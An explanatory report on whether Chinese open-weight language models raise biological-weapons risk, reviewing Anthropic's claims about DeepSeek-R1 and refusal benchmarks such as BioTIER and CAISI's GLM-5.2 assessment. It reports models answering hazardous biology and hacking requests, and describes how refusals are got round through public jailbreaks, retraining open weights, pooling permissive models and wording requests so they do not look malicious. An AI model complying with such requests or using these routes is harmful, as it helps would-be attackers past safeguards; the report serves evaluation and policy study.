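# Do Chinese AI models add to biological weapons risk, or do they only refuse less?

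## What capability, refusal and uplift mean, and why they are confused

Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, publish large language models that anyone can download and run. Since early 2025 testers have asked these models about biological and chemical weapons, and the models have often answered questions that the leading US models decline. In 2025 Dario Amodei, who heads the US developer Anthropic, gave an early warning about one of them, DeepSeek's R1. People disagree about what such findings mean. A model that answers every weapons question may not add to the risk, because its answers may be wrong, or correct but no better than what the same person could get from a search engine, a textbook or another model.

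The confusion arises partly because people call a model "dangerous" based on quite different measurements. The compliance rate is the share of hazardous requests that a model answers instead of refusing, whether or not the answer is right. Capability is what the model can do in biology or chemistry when it tries to answer. Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task with the model, compared with using whatever else is available to them. A model can have a very high compliance rate but no useful capability, and a capable model can fail to give anyone uplift because the same help is available elsewhere.

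### Open weights and refusals

Training a language model produces a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it responds to text. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, users send their questions to computers that the developer controls or supervises, so the developer can watch for misuse and cut users off. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) names DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot as open rivals to closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and points out that anyone with enough computing power can use open models however they like, including for malign purposes.

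A developer that publishes a model's weights can later stop offering the file, but it cannot recall the copies people already have, and by default it does not see what anyone does with them (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*). But the largest models need hardware and skill that few individuals have.

Models learn to decline certain requests in refusal training, a separate stage after the main training run. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual methods in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). Developers show the model example requests paired with the replies they want, some of which are refusals, or they ask people to choose between replies and reward the model for producing the preferred kind. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle risky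 biology tasks, calls refusal training the primary way that developers reduce biosecurity risk in language models.

The same taxonomy includes a caveat, central to much of the dispute, that refusal training changes a model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capability, and that further training can undo that change. So a model that refuses may be as capable as one that answers. Developers can also try to limit the knowledge itself, for instance by filtering hazardous material out of the training data. A model trained this way might comply with a request but get the answer wrong.

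Safeguards exist at two levels. Model-level safeguards, such as refusals trained into the weights, are part of the download. System-level safeguards are the filters and monitoring that a host runs around the model, and someone who runs a private copy has none of them. A company that offers an open model as an online service can add its own filters, so the same weights may look stricter on one service than on another. A test result is hard to interpret without knowing which copy the testers used.

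### What each kind of test measures

A knowledge benchmark measures how many of a fixed set of expert questions a model answers correctly, as a proxy for hazardous capability. The best-known example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), with 1,273 multiple-choice questions in biology and 408 in chemistry. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, find that its questions often read like a science quiz. They put more trust in the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about troubleshooting laboratory work and draws on tacit knowledge that practitioners rarely write down. They still consider a low benchmark score a good sign that a model adds little risk but a high score ambiguous, because answering questions doesn't test for the equipment, materials and manual skill that a real attempt would need.

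A compliance test asks whether the model answers at all. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, built one at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and their scoring rules show what such a test can and cannot pick up. They wrote 398 prompts that they think a model should refuse from an ordinary user, and put each one to each model ten times. Where a provider's filter had not already blocked the request, three other models voted on whether the reply contained the substance of what the prompt had asked for. A warning followed by the substance counted as an answer. Vague or merely related information counted as a refusal. Nobody checked whether the answers were true. (Their paper uses "compliance" for correctly refusing these prompts, the opposite of the usage here.)

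For that reason Marshall and colleagues describe their measure as an upper bound on access to information. That seems right for people who ask as the test did, but perhaps not for someone more persistent, because each of the ten runs was a single message, with no follow-up and no attempt to get round a refusal. Unlike a knowledge benchmark, a refusal test also has no answer key. *BioSecBench-Refusal* notes that no single answer is correct, because developers can reasonably disagree about how much legitimate biology to block for the sake of safety.

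Unlike capability and refusal tests, uplift studies involve people attempting a task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, adopts a definition in which these studies measure how a model changes people's performance compared with existing tools such as internet search, often by randomly assigning participants to one or the other. Uplift studies are slow and expensive, and researchers cannot ethically test the tasks that matter most, so they run few of these studies and rely on capability and refusal tests instead.

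### A correct answer needs both compliance and knowledge

The relation between compliance and capability fits on one line:

P(correct hazardous answer) = P(complies) × P(correct given that it complies)

Tests of ordinary factual knowledge already make this split. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) reports both the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and the share it answers correctly among those it attempts.

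Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A complies with 90% of hazardous requests and gets 40% of its answers right, while model B complies with 45% and gets 60% right. B is more capable, because if both models stopped refusing and kept their current accuracy, B would answer 60% of requests correctly and A 40%. But A looks twice as bad as B on a compliance test. A also scores higher on a knowledge benchmark that counts refusals as wrong answers, with 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% against B's 0.45 × 0.6 = 27%, so a reader could easily mistake A for the more capable model.

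The relevant figures depend on the user. For someone who uses both models as released, they are 36% for A and 27% for B. For someone who can retrain an open-weight model, they are closer to 40% and 60%, because B's refusals are not much of an obstacle to that person.

The example explains why McCaslin and colleagues want evaluators to state which safeguards were on and how many questions the model refused. A low score may mean that the model knows little, that safeguards suppressed its answers, or that the testers did a poor job of drawing out what it could do. The opposite error is also possible. Suppose model A improves until 80% of its answers are right, while it still complies with 90% of requests. It now answers 72% of hazardous requests correctly, twice the earlier share, but its compliance score is unchanged. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risk in language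 models, makes the general point that capability can rise with no change in refusals, and that no measure based on refusals would detect the rise.

Comparing models' accuracy on only the questions they answered can also mislead, because models refuse different questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factual accuracy tests, warns that scoring only attempted questions "incentivizes hedging", since a model can raise its score by skipping questions it is likely to get wrong. Model B answers 45 questions in 100 and gets 27 right, which is 60% of those it answers. Suppose the 55 it refuses are mostly hard, and it would get only 11 of them right. Without refusals it would then score 38%, still behind A's 40%. B would beat A only if it got more than 13 of those 55 right, or about 24%. The 60% is a fair estimate of B's accuracy on all 100 questions if its refusals are unrelated to difficulty,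 and an underestimate if the questions it refuses are easier than the ones it answers.

Testers can partly separate capability from refusal in two ways. They can compare models on only the questions that every model answered, though these may be the mildest in the set. They can also test versions of the models that do not refuse. This comes closer to measuring capability, but McCaslin and colleagues note that the retraining that removes refusals can also make a model worse at the subject.

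### Three hypotheses about Chinese models

Most claims about Chinese models and biological weapons amount to one of three hypotheses, and they predict different things.

The capability hypothesis is that Chinese models are more capable in weapons-relevant biology than other models of similar general ability. If so, they should outscore those models on knowledge benchmarks when no model refuses, and the lead should be wider on hazardous topics than on the rest of biology. People using them should also perform better in uplift trials. Such a lead could arise without anyone in China intending it, for example if US developers filtered hazardous material out of their training data and Chinese developers did not.

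According to the refusal hypothesis, Chinese models have ordinary capability but rarely refuse. If so, their knowledge scores should roughly match their general ability, and they should comply much more often than guarded models. Any lead they have in correct answers to hazardous questions should shrink or disappear when refusals are removed from both groups of models.

The open-model hypothesis is that all competent open models refuse few requests, wherever they come from. It predicts that open models from the United States or France will comply about as often as Chinese ones of similar ability.

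The refusal hypothesis can be true while the open-model hypothesis is false. For example, a Chinese open model and a US open model might each answer 50% of hazardous questions correctly when they refuse nothing (these numbers are also invented). As released, the Chinese model complies with 90% of requests and the US model with 40%, so they answer 45% and 20% of requests correctly, respectively. The whole gap comes from refusals. Openness does not explain it, because the US model is also open and refuses most requests. The Chinese developer could have trained its model to refuse more but did not. If the US model also complied with 90% of requests, the gap would disappear, and whether a model was Chinese would no longer explain anything.

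The easiest comparison to run, between a Chinese open model and a guarded US closed model, cannot separate the refusal hypothesis from the open-model hypothesis, because the two models differ in country, in whether their weights are public and in the filters around them. Separating the hypotheses requires testing a non-Chinese open model of similar ability alongside these two. A single such model with a low compliance rate would disprove the claim that all competent open models comply, so the claim worth testing is probably that most of them do.

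Anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it to refuse less, so the US model's 40% compliance rate in the example applies only while the model is unmodified. If a skilled user retrains it, the difference between the two models could be small. The open-model hypothesis may therefore be false for models as people download them but close to true for models that a determined user has retrained.

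### Compared with what

Uplift and marginal risk are both differences, so they depend on the baseline subtracted. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what existing models and other sources already make possible. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines it relative to a chosen baseline and notes that developers choose different ones. Suppose that someone with a search engine and a new Chinese open model has a 31% chance of completing some task. This figure and the others below are invented.

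| What the person would otherwise use | Chance of success with that | Added by the Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Books, with no AI and no search engine | 5% | 26 points |
| A search engine | 20% | 11 points |
| A search engine and a guarded closed model | 22% | 9 points |
| A search engine and another open model with few refusals | 30% | 1 point |

All four rows describe the same model. The first two are the relevant ones for judging whether language models matter at all for biological weapons. Kapoor and colleagues give an example in which the choice of row decides the conclusion. Open models can produce accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but this is less alarming because the same information is already on the internet. The row with the guarded closed model shows what a user gains by switching to a model that refuses less. That comparison is valid only if the closed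 model's safeguards hold, and Kapoor and colleagues caution against taking that for granted.

The last row bears most directly on whether a particular release changed anything. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. It concedes that most current evaluations do not make this comparison systematically.

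*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that when developers compare new models only with earlier AI, and not with a baseline without AI, they can come to accept a gradual rise in risk as normal. If ten open models in a row each add one point, each increase seems negligible, but the total is ten points. The same problem could arise here, because the "other open model" in the last row may itself be an earlier Chinese release. The one-point difference would then be a fair measure of what the newest model adds, but it would not show how much Chinese models have added as a group.

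## What Anthropic reported about DeepSeek-R1

Amodei gave his warning in February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1, in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. He said Anthropic runs national security evaluations, which test whether a model can generate information about biological weapons that isn't on Google or easy to find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model had done the worst of basically any model Anthropic had tested, "in that it had absolutely no blocks whatsoever against generating this information".

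"Worst" here is a judgement about refusals. The evaluation also partly tests capability, since it covers information that a search would not turn up, and "this information" suggests that the model produced some of it. But Amodei did not say how much it produced, how much of that was correct, which version of the model was tested, or how many questions were used. He then said, "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way," though he thought they might become so later that year or in the next. Earlier in the interview he had said that what matters most for security is how powerful a model is, and that a model which is "not that powerful" is no concern whether or not its developer releases the weights. By that standard, he was criticising DeepSeek's safety practice, not claiming that R1 had made an attack easier.

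Headlines left out the caveat. One example is *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek for Poor Performance in Bioweapons Safety Test* (2025), from the Chinese technology outlet TMTPOST. The wording is also ambiguous, because a model could perform poorly in a bioweapons test by knowing very little about bioweapons.

A month later, in a filing to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Anthropic (2025) stated that DeepSeek "does not demonstrate direct national security-relevant capabilities", but that R1 had answered most questions about biological weaponization, even when the wording was clearly malicious. Anthropic expressed more concern about the capability of its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had shown "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support parts of biological weapons development. Press coverage again emphasized that R1 would provide information about biological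 weapons, as in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek*.

### Clark's testimony on capability

Anthropic gave its first figures on 25 June 2025, when Jack Clark, a co-founder and its head of policy, testified before the US House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic had tested both the original R1 and DeepSeek's update, R1-0528. According to *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025), each version was about six months behind the US frontier when it was released, on some of the evaluations that Anthropic uses for its own models.

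In biology, the gap was larger than "six months" may suggest. On a set of evaluations about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, the original R1 scored about 17 out of 100 and R1-0528 about 22. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, scored about 50, and Claude Sonnet 4, released that May, scored over 80. On most other biodefence evaluations, R1-0528 did about as well as Anthropic's October 2024 model, or worse.

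The one exception was the hardest questions in an evaluation about biological weaponization, where R1 beat the newest Claude models and both R1 and the Claude models beat human experts. Clark gives no scores or explanation for this result. Claude may have refused some of the questions and had its refusals scored as wrong answers, or R1 may have been better at them. The result is the testimony's only support for the capability hypothesis, that Chinese models know more about weapons than their general ability would predict, and it is weak evidence.

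### The 24 questions

Clark's main evidence about refusals is a test of 24 expert-level questions on biological weaponization, all of which experts had rated as concerning. R1-0528 refused 4 of them. Two unnamed Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

| Model | Refused | Answered | Refusal rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 | 4 | 20 | 17% | 7–36% |
| First Claude 4 model | 13 | 11 | 54% | 35–72% |
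| Second Claude 4 model | 12 | 12 | 50% | 31–69% |

The last column, which is not in the testimony, gives the range of underlying refusal rates that fit each of Clark's counts reasonably well, calculated with Wilson's method, a standard one for small samples. The ranges are wide, and there can be a real difference even though they overlap. If R1-0528 and the first Claude model had the same tendency to refuse, a gap as large as 4 against 13 would occur in only about 1.5% of such tests, and one as large as 4 against 12 in about 3% (both by Fisher's exact test). R1-0528 therefore very probably refuses less, but how much less is unclear, since the 95% interval for the gap between 17% and 54% runs from about 10 to 58 percentage points.

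These calculations assume that the 24 questions are a random sample of similar questions and that each model's results are independent of the others'. If every model got the same 24 questions, comparing their results question by question would be more precise, but Anthropic published only totals.

The Claude models answered about half of the questions. Clark wrote that R1-0528 fell significantly below an "expected 50% refusal threshold" for such dangerous content. He did not explain where the threshold comes from, and one of the Claude models refused exactly 50% of the questions. The gap between the Claude models and R1-0528 looks larger when measured by refusals than by answers. The Claude models refused about three times as many questions as R1-0528, while R1-0528 answered between 1.7 and 1.8 times as many as they did.

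The testimony omits several details that would help interpret the counts. It does not define a refusal, so a vague reply or a warning followed by an answer could be counted either way. It also does not give the number of attempts per question or specify whether Anthropic ran R1-0528 on its own computers or through an online service with its own filters. Anthropic did not publish the questions, and Clark had a good reason for this, since developers could train their models to pass a public test. A detailed list of concerning weapons questions might also be hazardous. The most useful missing number is the share of each model's answers that were correct, and neither reason applies to withholding it.

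That number could reverse the comparison. R1-0528 answered 20 questions and the second Claude model answered 12, so R1-0528 gave more correct answers only if its accuracy was more than 60% of Claude's. If the two differed as much as on the pathogen evaluations, with 22% of R1-0528's answers correct and 80% of Claude's, R1-0528 would have answered 4 or 5 questions correctly and Claude 9 or 10. The model that refused more would then have given more correct help. If both were right 80% of the time, R1-0528 would have answered 16 correctly and Claude 9 or 10. Both cases are conceivable, the first because of the pathogen scores and the second because of R1's lead on the hardest weaponization questions.

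Clark's figures fit the refusal hypothesis best, because R1 lagged on most capability tests and rarely refused. They aren't enough to test the open-model hypothesis, because Clark gives refusal counts for only one open model, R1-0528. Amodei's "basically any model we'd ever tested" implies a wider comparison, but he did not list the other models.

### What Clark told Congress about the risk

At the hearing, Clark claimed more than his figures support. *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025), the hearing transcript, records an exchange about a blog post promoting anorexia, which DeepSeek's model had agreed to write and Claude had not. Clark replied that DeepSeek tests for alignment with Communist Party doctrine and "does not do safety interventions beyond that". But his written testimony for the same day reports that R1-0528 refused 4 of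 24 weapons questions. Those refusals are also hard to reconcile with Amodei's "no blocks whatsoever", though Amodei was speaking before R1-0528 existed and perhaps about different questions. DeepSeek may have made the model stricter after he spoke, or he may have been speaking loosely.

In September, Clark answered further questions from members in writing. Representative Haley Stevens assumed that R1 rarely refused questions about biological weapons, while US models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests". In Clark (2025), *Questions for the Record*, he repeated the counts of 4, 13 and 12 without pointing out that they contradict her assumption about Claude.

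Anthropic's clearest statement on capability is in the same answer, which says its evaluations had found that the R1 models "did not possess capabilities that would create materially new national security risks". On biodefence evaluations, R1-0528 had made limited progress and performed comparably to the original R1, which is consistent with the small rise from 17 to 22 points in June.

"Materially new" limits this statement to marginal risk, so it does not rule out that R1 could give someone real help. Clark still warned that uninhibited models like R1-0528 could help people pursue harmful goals where "properly safeguarded models" would refuse. On Anthropic's own test, however, the Claude models let about half of the questions through.

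Anthropic's treatment of its own models fits this ranking of capability. Ho and Berg recount that the company released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections, designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons. Anthropic called this a precaution and cited continued improvement in the relevant knowledge. So in mid-2025 it had stricter safeguards on a model it thought might be approaching dangerous capability, while it judged that R1, which had weak refusals, posed no materially new risk.

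### Anthropic's interests, and the reaction in China

Many Chinese commentators took the February interview as an argument about power. ChinaTalk's follow-up, *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek*, collected reactions from the social media platforms WeChat and Weibo. One WeChat account agreed that AI safety is important but warned against people who use it as a shield for "technological hegemony". Another accused Amodei of double standards because he criticised DeepSeek's safety while inviting its engineers to work in the United States. (He had told Schneider that this was his "number one hope".) An investment blog thought he was shifting responsibility for AI risk onto China. Some accounts posted full translations of the interview. One of these later disappeared from WeChat, but others that included the same remarks about authoritarian government stayed up.

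The reactions that ChinaTalk quotes are about Amodei's motives, and none disputes the test result. A Weibo user also objected that many people already found Claude's safety measures too restrictive. A higher refusal rate is only an improvement if the model refuses the right requests, and the 24 questions were all hazardous, so the test can't measure how often a model refuses harmless ones.

The suspicion about motives has some basis. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and it used all of these occasions to ask for tighter export controls on the chips that Chinese developers need. In the interview, Amodei wanted to ban sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which were still allowed. In September, after describing the R1 tests, Clark called for keeping DeepSeek from the computing infrastructure it would need to overtake US developers. But Amodei did not base his case for controls on biological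 weapons. He told ChinaTalk that most of the implications came simply from a Chinese company having produced a strong model.

Anthropic's concession that DeepSeek trails by six months is somewhat more credible because it weakens the alarm, but it also advertises Claude and supports Clark's argument that a shortage of chips is holding DeepSeek back. R1's lead on the hardest weaponization questions and Claude's own refusal rate of about 50% are better evidence of candour, because Anthropic had no commercial reason to report them. Some outside evidence also supports the finding that R1 has a low refusal rate. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) found R1-0528 less safe than Claude Sonnet 4 on prompts about chemical and biological weapons and drugs. Anthropic is so far the only source for the capability scores.

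### DeepSeek's own safety tests

DeepSeek does not seem to have replied to Anthropic directly. The closest thing to a reply is a safety report in its paper on the model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by Guo, Yang and colleagues. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) covered the report in September, when the journal *Nature* published the paper.

Guo and colleagues wrote 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English and had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort the replies into safe, unsafe and refused. They tested R1 alone and with the "risk control system" of DeepSeek's online service, in which a keyword list flags suspicious conversations and a second model reviews them. Alone, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the questions and refused 5.6%. With the risk control system, unsafe answers fell to 8.5% and refusals rose to 27.3%. They advise developers who build services on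 R1 to add a similar system.

DeepSeek and Anthropic therefore agree that the bare model refuses little. But Guo and colleagues describe R1's built-in safety as moderate and comparable to that of GPT-4o, which gave 22.0% unsafe answers. Their results also show that counting refusals is a flawed way to measure safety. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused only 3.6% of the questions, fewer than R1, but 10.7% of its answers were unsafe, because it more often replied with a caution or a harmless answer.

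None of this settles the dispute about biological weapons. The test has 28 subcategories, including terrorism and drugs, but none for biological weapons, and its questions also cover topics such as discrimination and family ethics. The paper does acknowledge that when someone gets past R1's safeguards, the model's stronger reasoning can make a dangerous plan more workable, and it gives explosives as an example.

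In June, Clark also wrote that DeepSeek, unlike the US frontier labs, had published no policy requiring it to test its models for dangerous capabilities. In September he wrote that it had not publicly committed to the basics of responsible development. The second claim is too strong. Singer (2025) reported in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a set of AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. They promised to probe their models for severe threats and to be open about what the models can do, though these general pledges are still much less than a published testing policy.

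DeepSeek may have done more testing than it has disclosed. The *South China Morning Post*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the company had privately completed an evaluation of frontier risks. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, add that the evaluation's scope and timing are unknown and that attempts to reach DeepSeek for comment failed.

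## Tests of how often models answer hazardous requests

Since Clark's testimony, other organisations have run larger tests of the same kind on newer models. Chinese open-weight models consistently refused less often than the most heavily guarded US services, but the size of the gap varied. In 2026, three organisations tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released that June. It refused none of the biology tasks in one test, about a third of the biology requests in another, and most of the openly malicious hacking requests in the third. Differences between the tests probably explain much of this variation.

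### Differences in design

Fifteen specialists with doctorates in virology, microbiology and related fields wrote the 542 prompts in SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark by hand. Each prompt was included only after three rounds of expert review ended in agreement. Of the 398 prompts that a model should refuse, 249 concern knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe, and Marshall and colleagues want models to refuse these to almost everyone. They would let vetted scientists get answers to the other 149, which concern legitimate research that someone could exploit. The remaining 144 prompts are harmless and test whether a model refuses too much. An earlier benchmark, FORTRESS, also pairs dangerous requests with harmless ones, but it covers political violence and other crimes as well as weapons.

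Test designers also decide how openly a prompt shows bad intent. A prompt can state a harmful purpose, ask a technical question without giving a reason, or present the question as part of a research project. BioTIER mixes these so that a model cannot score well just by reacting to alarming words, and some of its prompts name no organism. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested refusals of hacking requests in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). All 30 requests state a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because so many hacking tasks also have innocent uses. The 46 hazardous tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal* instead read like ordinary laboratory work, and the hazard becomes apparent only when the AI agent analyses an attached file, such as a protein sequence.

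Testers mostly use other language models to decide whether a reply is a refusal, but they use different criteria. BioTIER's three judge models count a partial answer as an answer, while CAISI reports the share of replies that its graders consider "fully compliant". A reply that contains half of what the user asked for would therefore raise a model's compliance rate on BioTIER but not on CAISI's test. When a reply is empty, BioTIER's judges score the model's written reasoning if it is available. This rule probably affects open models more, since closed services often hide the reasoning.

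CAISI says its biology benchmark assesses compliance and detail, "not accuracy", which BioTIER doesn't check either. CAISI measures detail by listing relevant keywords for each question and counting how many appear in the reply. This distinguishes detailed replies from thin ones, but a reply could use all the keywords and still be wrong.

### CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with US models

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Its refusals therefore matter more than a weaker model's. On CAISI's private set of sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied less often than the other Chinese models tested, from DeepSeek and Moonshot, but much more often than the US models, from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its replies also contained more relevant detail than those of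 the US models.

CAISI repeated the test with publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. GLM-5.2 seemed moderately robust to them, and the jailbreaks often made its replies less detailed. It still complied more often than the US models.

However, CAISI tested the Chinese and US models under different conditions. It downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on its own servers without filters. It used the US models through their public services, with the developers' filters on. It did not test Z.ai's and DeepSeek's own online services, which it warns might give different results.

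This is a reasonable way to find out what a malicious user could get, because that person can run GLM-5.2 without filters but can't do the same with Claude. It is weaker evidence about refusal training, because the US models were tested with filters and the Chinese models without them. The results could therefore differ even if all the developers had trained their models to refuse equally often. CAISI had versions of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the filters off, and used them in its capability tests. It could have separated the effects of training and filters by asking those versions the biology questions too.

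Other tests suggest that the filters make a large difference. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, OpenAI's filter blocked GPT-5.5 on 40% of a set of legitimate research tasks, while the model itself refused only about 7% of the tasks that got through, or 4% of the full set. In DeepSeek's own test of R1, refusals also rose sharply once the company added its risk control system.

A change at Google allows a rough estimate of how much filters widen the gap between US and Chinese models. When Marshall and colleagues first ran BioTIER on Gemini 3.1 Pro, it refused 45.5% of the hazardous requests, and none of those refusals came from a filter. By July 2026 it refused 73.5%, and nearly all of the refusals came from a filter. GLM-5.2 refused 33.4% on the same test, so the gap between the two models was about 12 points before the filter and 40 points after it. CAISI's gap might shrink by a similar proportion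 without filters. However, its biology test did not include Gemini, and Claude's refusals may depend more on training than Gemini's do.

CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily someone can misuse a model, because it tested only prompting and did not remove any refusals. This lower bound is compatible with Marshall and colleagues' upper bound on how much information a model gives away.

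### BioTIER's results for 52 models

Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers between April and July 2026. They retested four of the closed models on 2 July. The table shows some of the refusal rates on the 398 hazardous prompts.

| Model | Developer's country | Weights | Refused, first run | Refused, July re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | US | Closed | 96.4% | – |
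| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | Closed | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | US | Closed | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | US | Closed | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | Open | 47.1% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | US | Closed | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | US | Open | 37.1% | – |
| GLM-5.2 | China | Open | 33.4% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | US | Closed | 28.1% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | China | Open | 5.6% | – |

Alibaba's Qwen3.5 397B and Qwen3.7 Max each refused between 30% and 33% of the requests, slightly fewer than GLM-5.2. An older Qwen model, two of Moonshot's Kimi models and DeepSeek V4 Pro each refused less than 30%. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest refusal rate of all 52 models.

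The Chinese models rarely refuse, as the refusal hypothesis predicts, but the same is true of many other models. Three models from the French company Mistral refused 9% to 10% of the hazardous requests, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B refused less than 30%. Claude Sonnet 4, a closed US model, refused fewer requests than GLM-5.2. Knowing that a model is Chinese doesn't help much in predicting how often it will refuse, once one knows whether it is open and how recent it is.

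Whether a model is open-weight predicts its refusal rate better than its country of origin does. Among the open-weight models in this group, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the highest refusal rate, at 47.1%. That is 14 percentage points above the Chinese model GLM-5.2, but OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b was less than 4 points above GLM-5.2. These figures moderately support the open-model hypothesis for models as people download them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the open model Beam refused 64.6% of the same prompts, so the pattern may already be changing.

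The US closed models also differ widely. In the July runs, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 differed by 43 points, while GPT-5.5 was only 5 points above gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download. Comparing a Chinese model with Claude therefore shows a much larger difference between the countries than comparing it with GPT-5.5. CAISI used both Claude and GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's own tests used Claude.

Refusal rates differ widely even among Claude models. Claude Opus 4 refused a little over 90% of BioTIER's hazardous prompts, while Sonnet 4 refused 28.1%. Marshall and colleagues attribute such differences to the AI Safety Level 3 protections, which Anthropic applies to its most capable models. In Clark's 24-question test, however, the two Claude 4 models refused almost equally often. If they were Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic may have tested them without filters, or its questions may have been very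 different from SecureBio's.

### Refusal rates in the period of DeepSeek-R1

BioTIER also covers older models, including US chatbots from around the time of the early 2025 alarm over DeepSeek's R1. R1 is not among its 52 models, so DeepSeek-V3.1 is the closest available substitute. It refused only 5.6% of the prompts, but Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused only about 9% to 12%, and OpenAI's GPT-4 series about 11% to 26%. Most well-known US chatbots of that period would therefore also have answered the large majority of these prompts.

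An important exception was OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released shortly before R1 and its most obvious US counterpart, which refused at least 65%. Amodei's complaint that R1 did worse than basically any other model is compatible with these results, since the worst model can trail the others by only a few points. The figures don't support the stronger claim that US developers generally had strict biological safeguards at the time and DeepSeek had discarded them.

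US refusal rates have risen since then. Gemini's rose from about 9–12% to 45–54% in the 3 series, before the new filter was added, and those of OpenAI's main line rose from 11–26% to roughly 47–73% with GPT-5 and its successors. Chinese models' rates have also risen, from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to about a third for GLM-5.2 and the newer Qwen models. These newer Chinese models refuse more often than most US chatbots did in early 2025.

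SecureBio ran all of these tests in 2026, and the scores of closed models can change without notice. Within weeks, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 28 points, GPT-5.5 lost 15 and Grok 4.20 lost 12. The same services might therefore have given different results in 2025. Downloaded weights are less affected because they stay the same unless someone alters them.

### Getting an answer from whichever model gives one

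Marshall and colleagues estimated how much a person seeking a hazardous answer gains by asking several models. They counted a prompt as answered if a model gave a substantive answer in at least four of its ten attempts. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 prompts. Adding a second permissive model raised the total to 384, and six models together reached 388. All 52 models consistently refused the remaining ten.

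SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open models are freely available. It estimates that closed models lead in capability by only about four months. The argument depends on that lead being small, because DeepSeek-V3.1 answering 95% of the prompts undermines Claude's refusals only to the extent that its answers are about as good as Claude's would have been, and BioTIER doesn't measure that.

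By the same figures, once anyone can download DeepSeek-V3.1, another model that rarely refuses gives access to at most nine more of the 398 answers. A newer release such as GLM-5.2 could therefore add to the risk mainly by giving better answers, which depends on its capability.

The guarded US services also answered many hazardous prompts. In the July runs, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 together answered about 60% of the hazardous prompts, counting a prompt as answered if any of the four answered it. Claude answered only prompts that at least one of the other three also answered. On one topic, which Marshall and colleagues leave unnamed for safety reasons, most of the 52 models answered every prompt. That topic accounted for more than 40% of the hazardous prompts that the four strictest Claude models answered.

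### The effect of wording

GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in tests by SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relies on TechCrunch's reporting. In the hacking test, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish. The article gives no comparable figure for Claude in biology.

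Dual-use tasks have both legitimate and harmful applications. A model that answers all of them may have no refusal training in biology, or may have training that only takes effect when a request looks malicious. The second explanation fits better with BioTIER, where the same model refused a third of the hazardous prompts.

CAISI found a similar pattern in its hacking tests. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI used public jailbreaks. But it never refused the 10 tasks that involved building working attacks on software and weren't presented as openly malicious. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent help with hacking when the request isn't overtly malicious.

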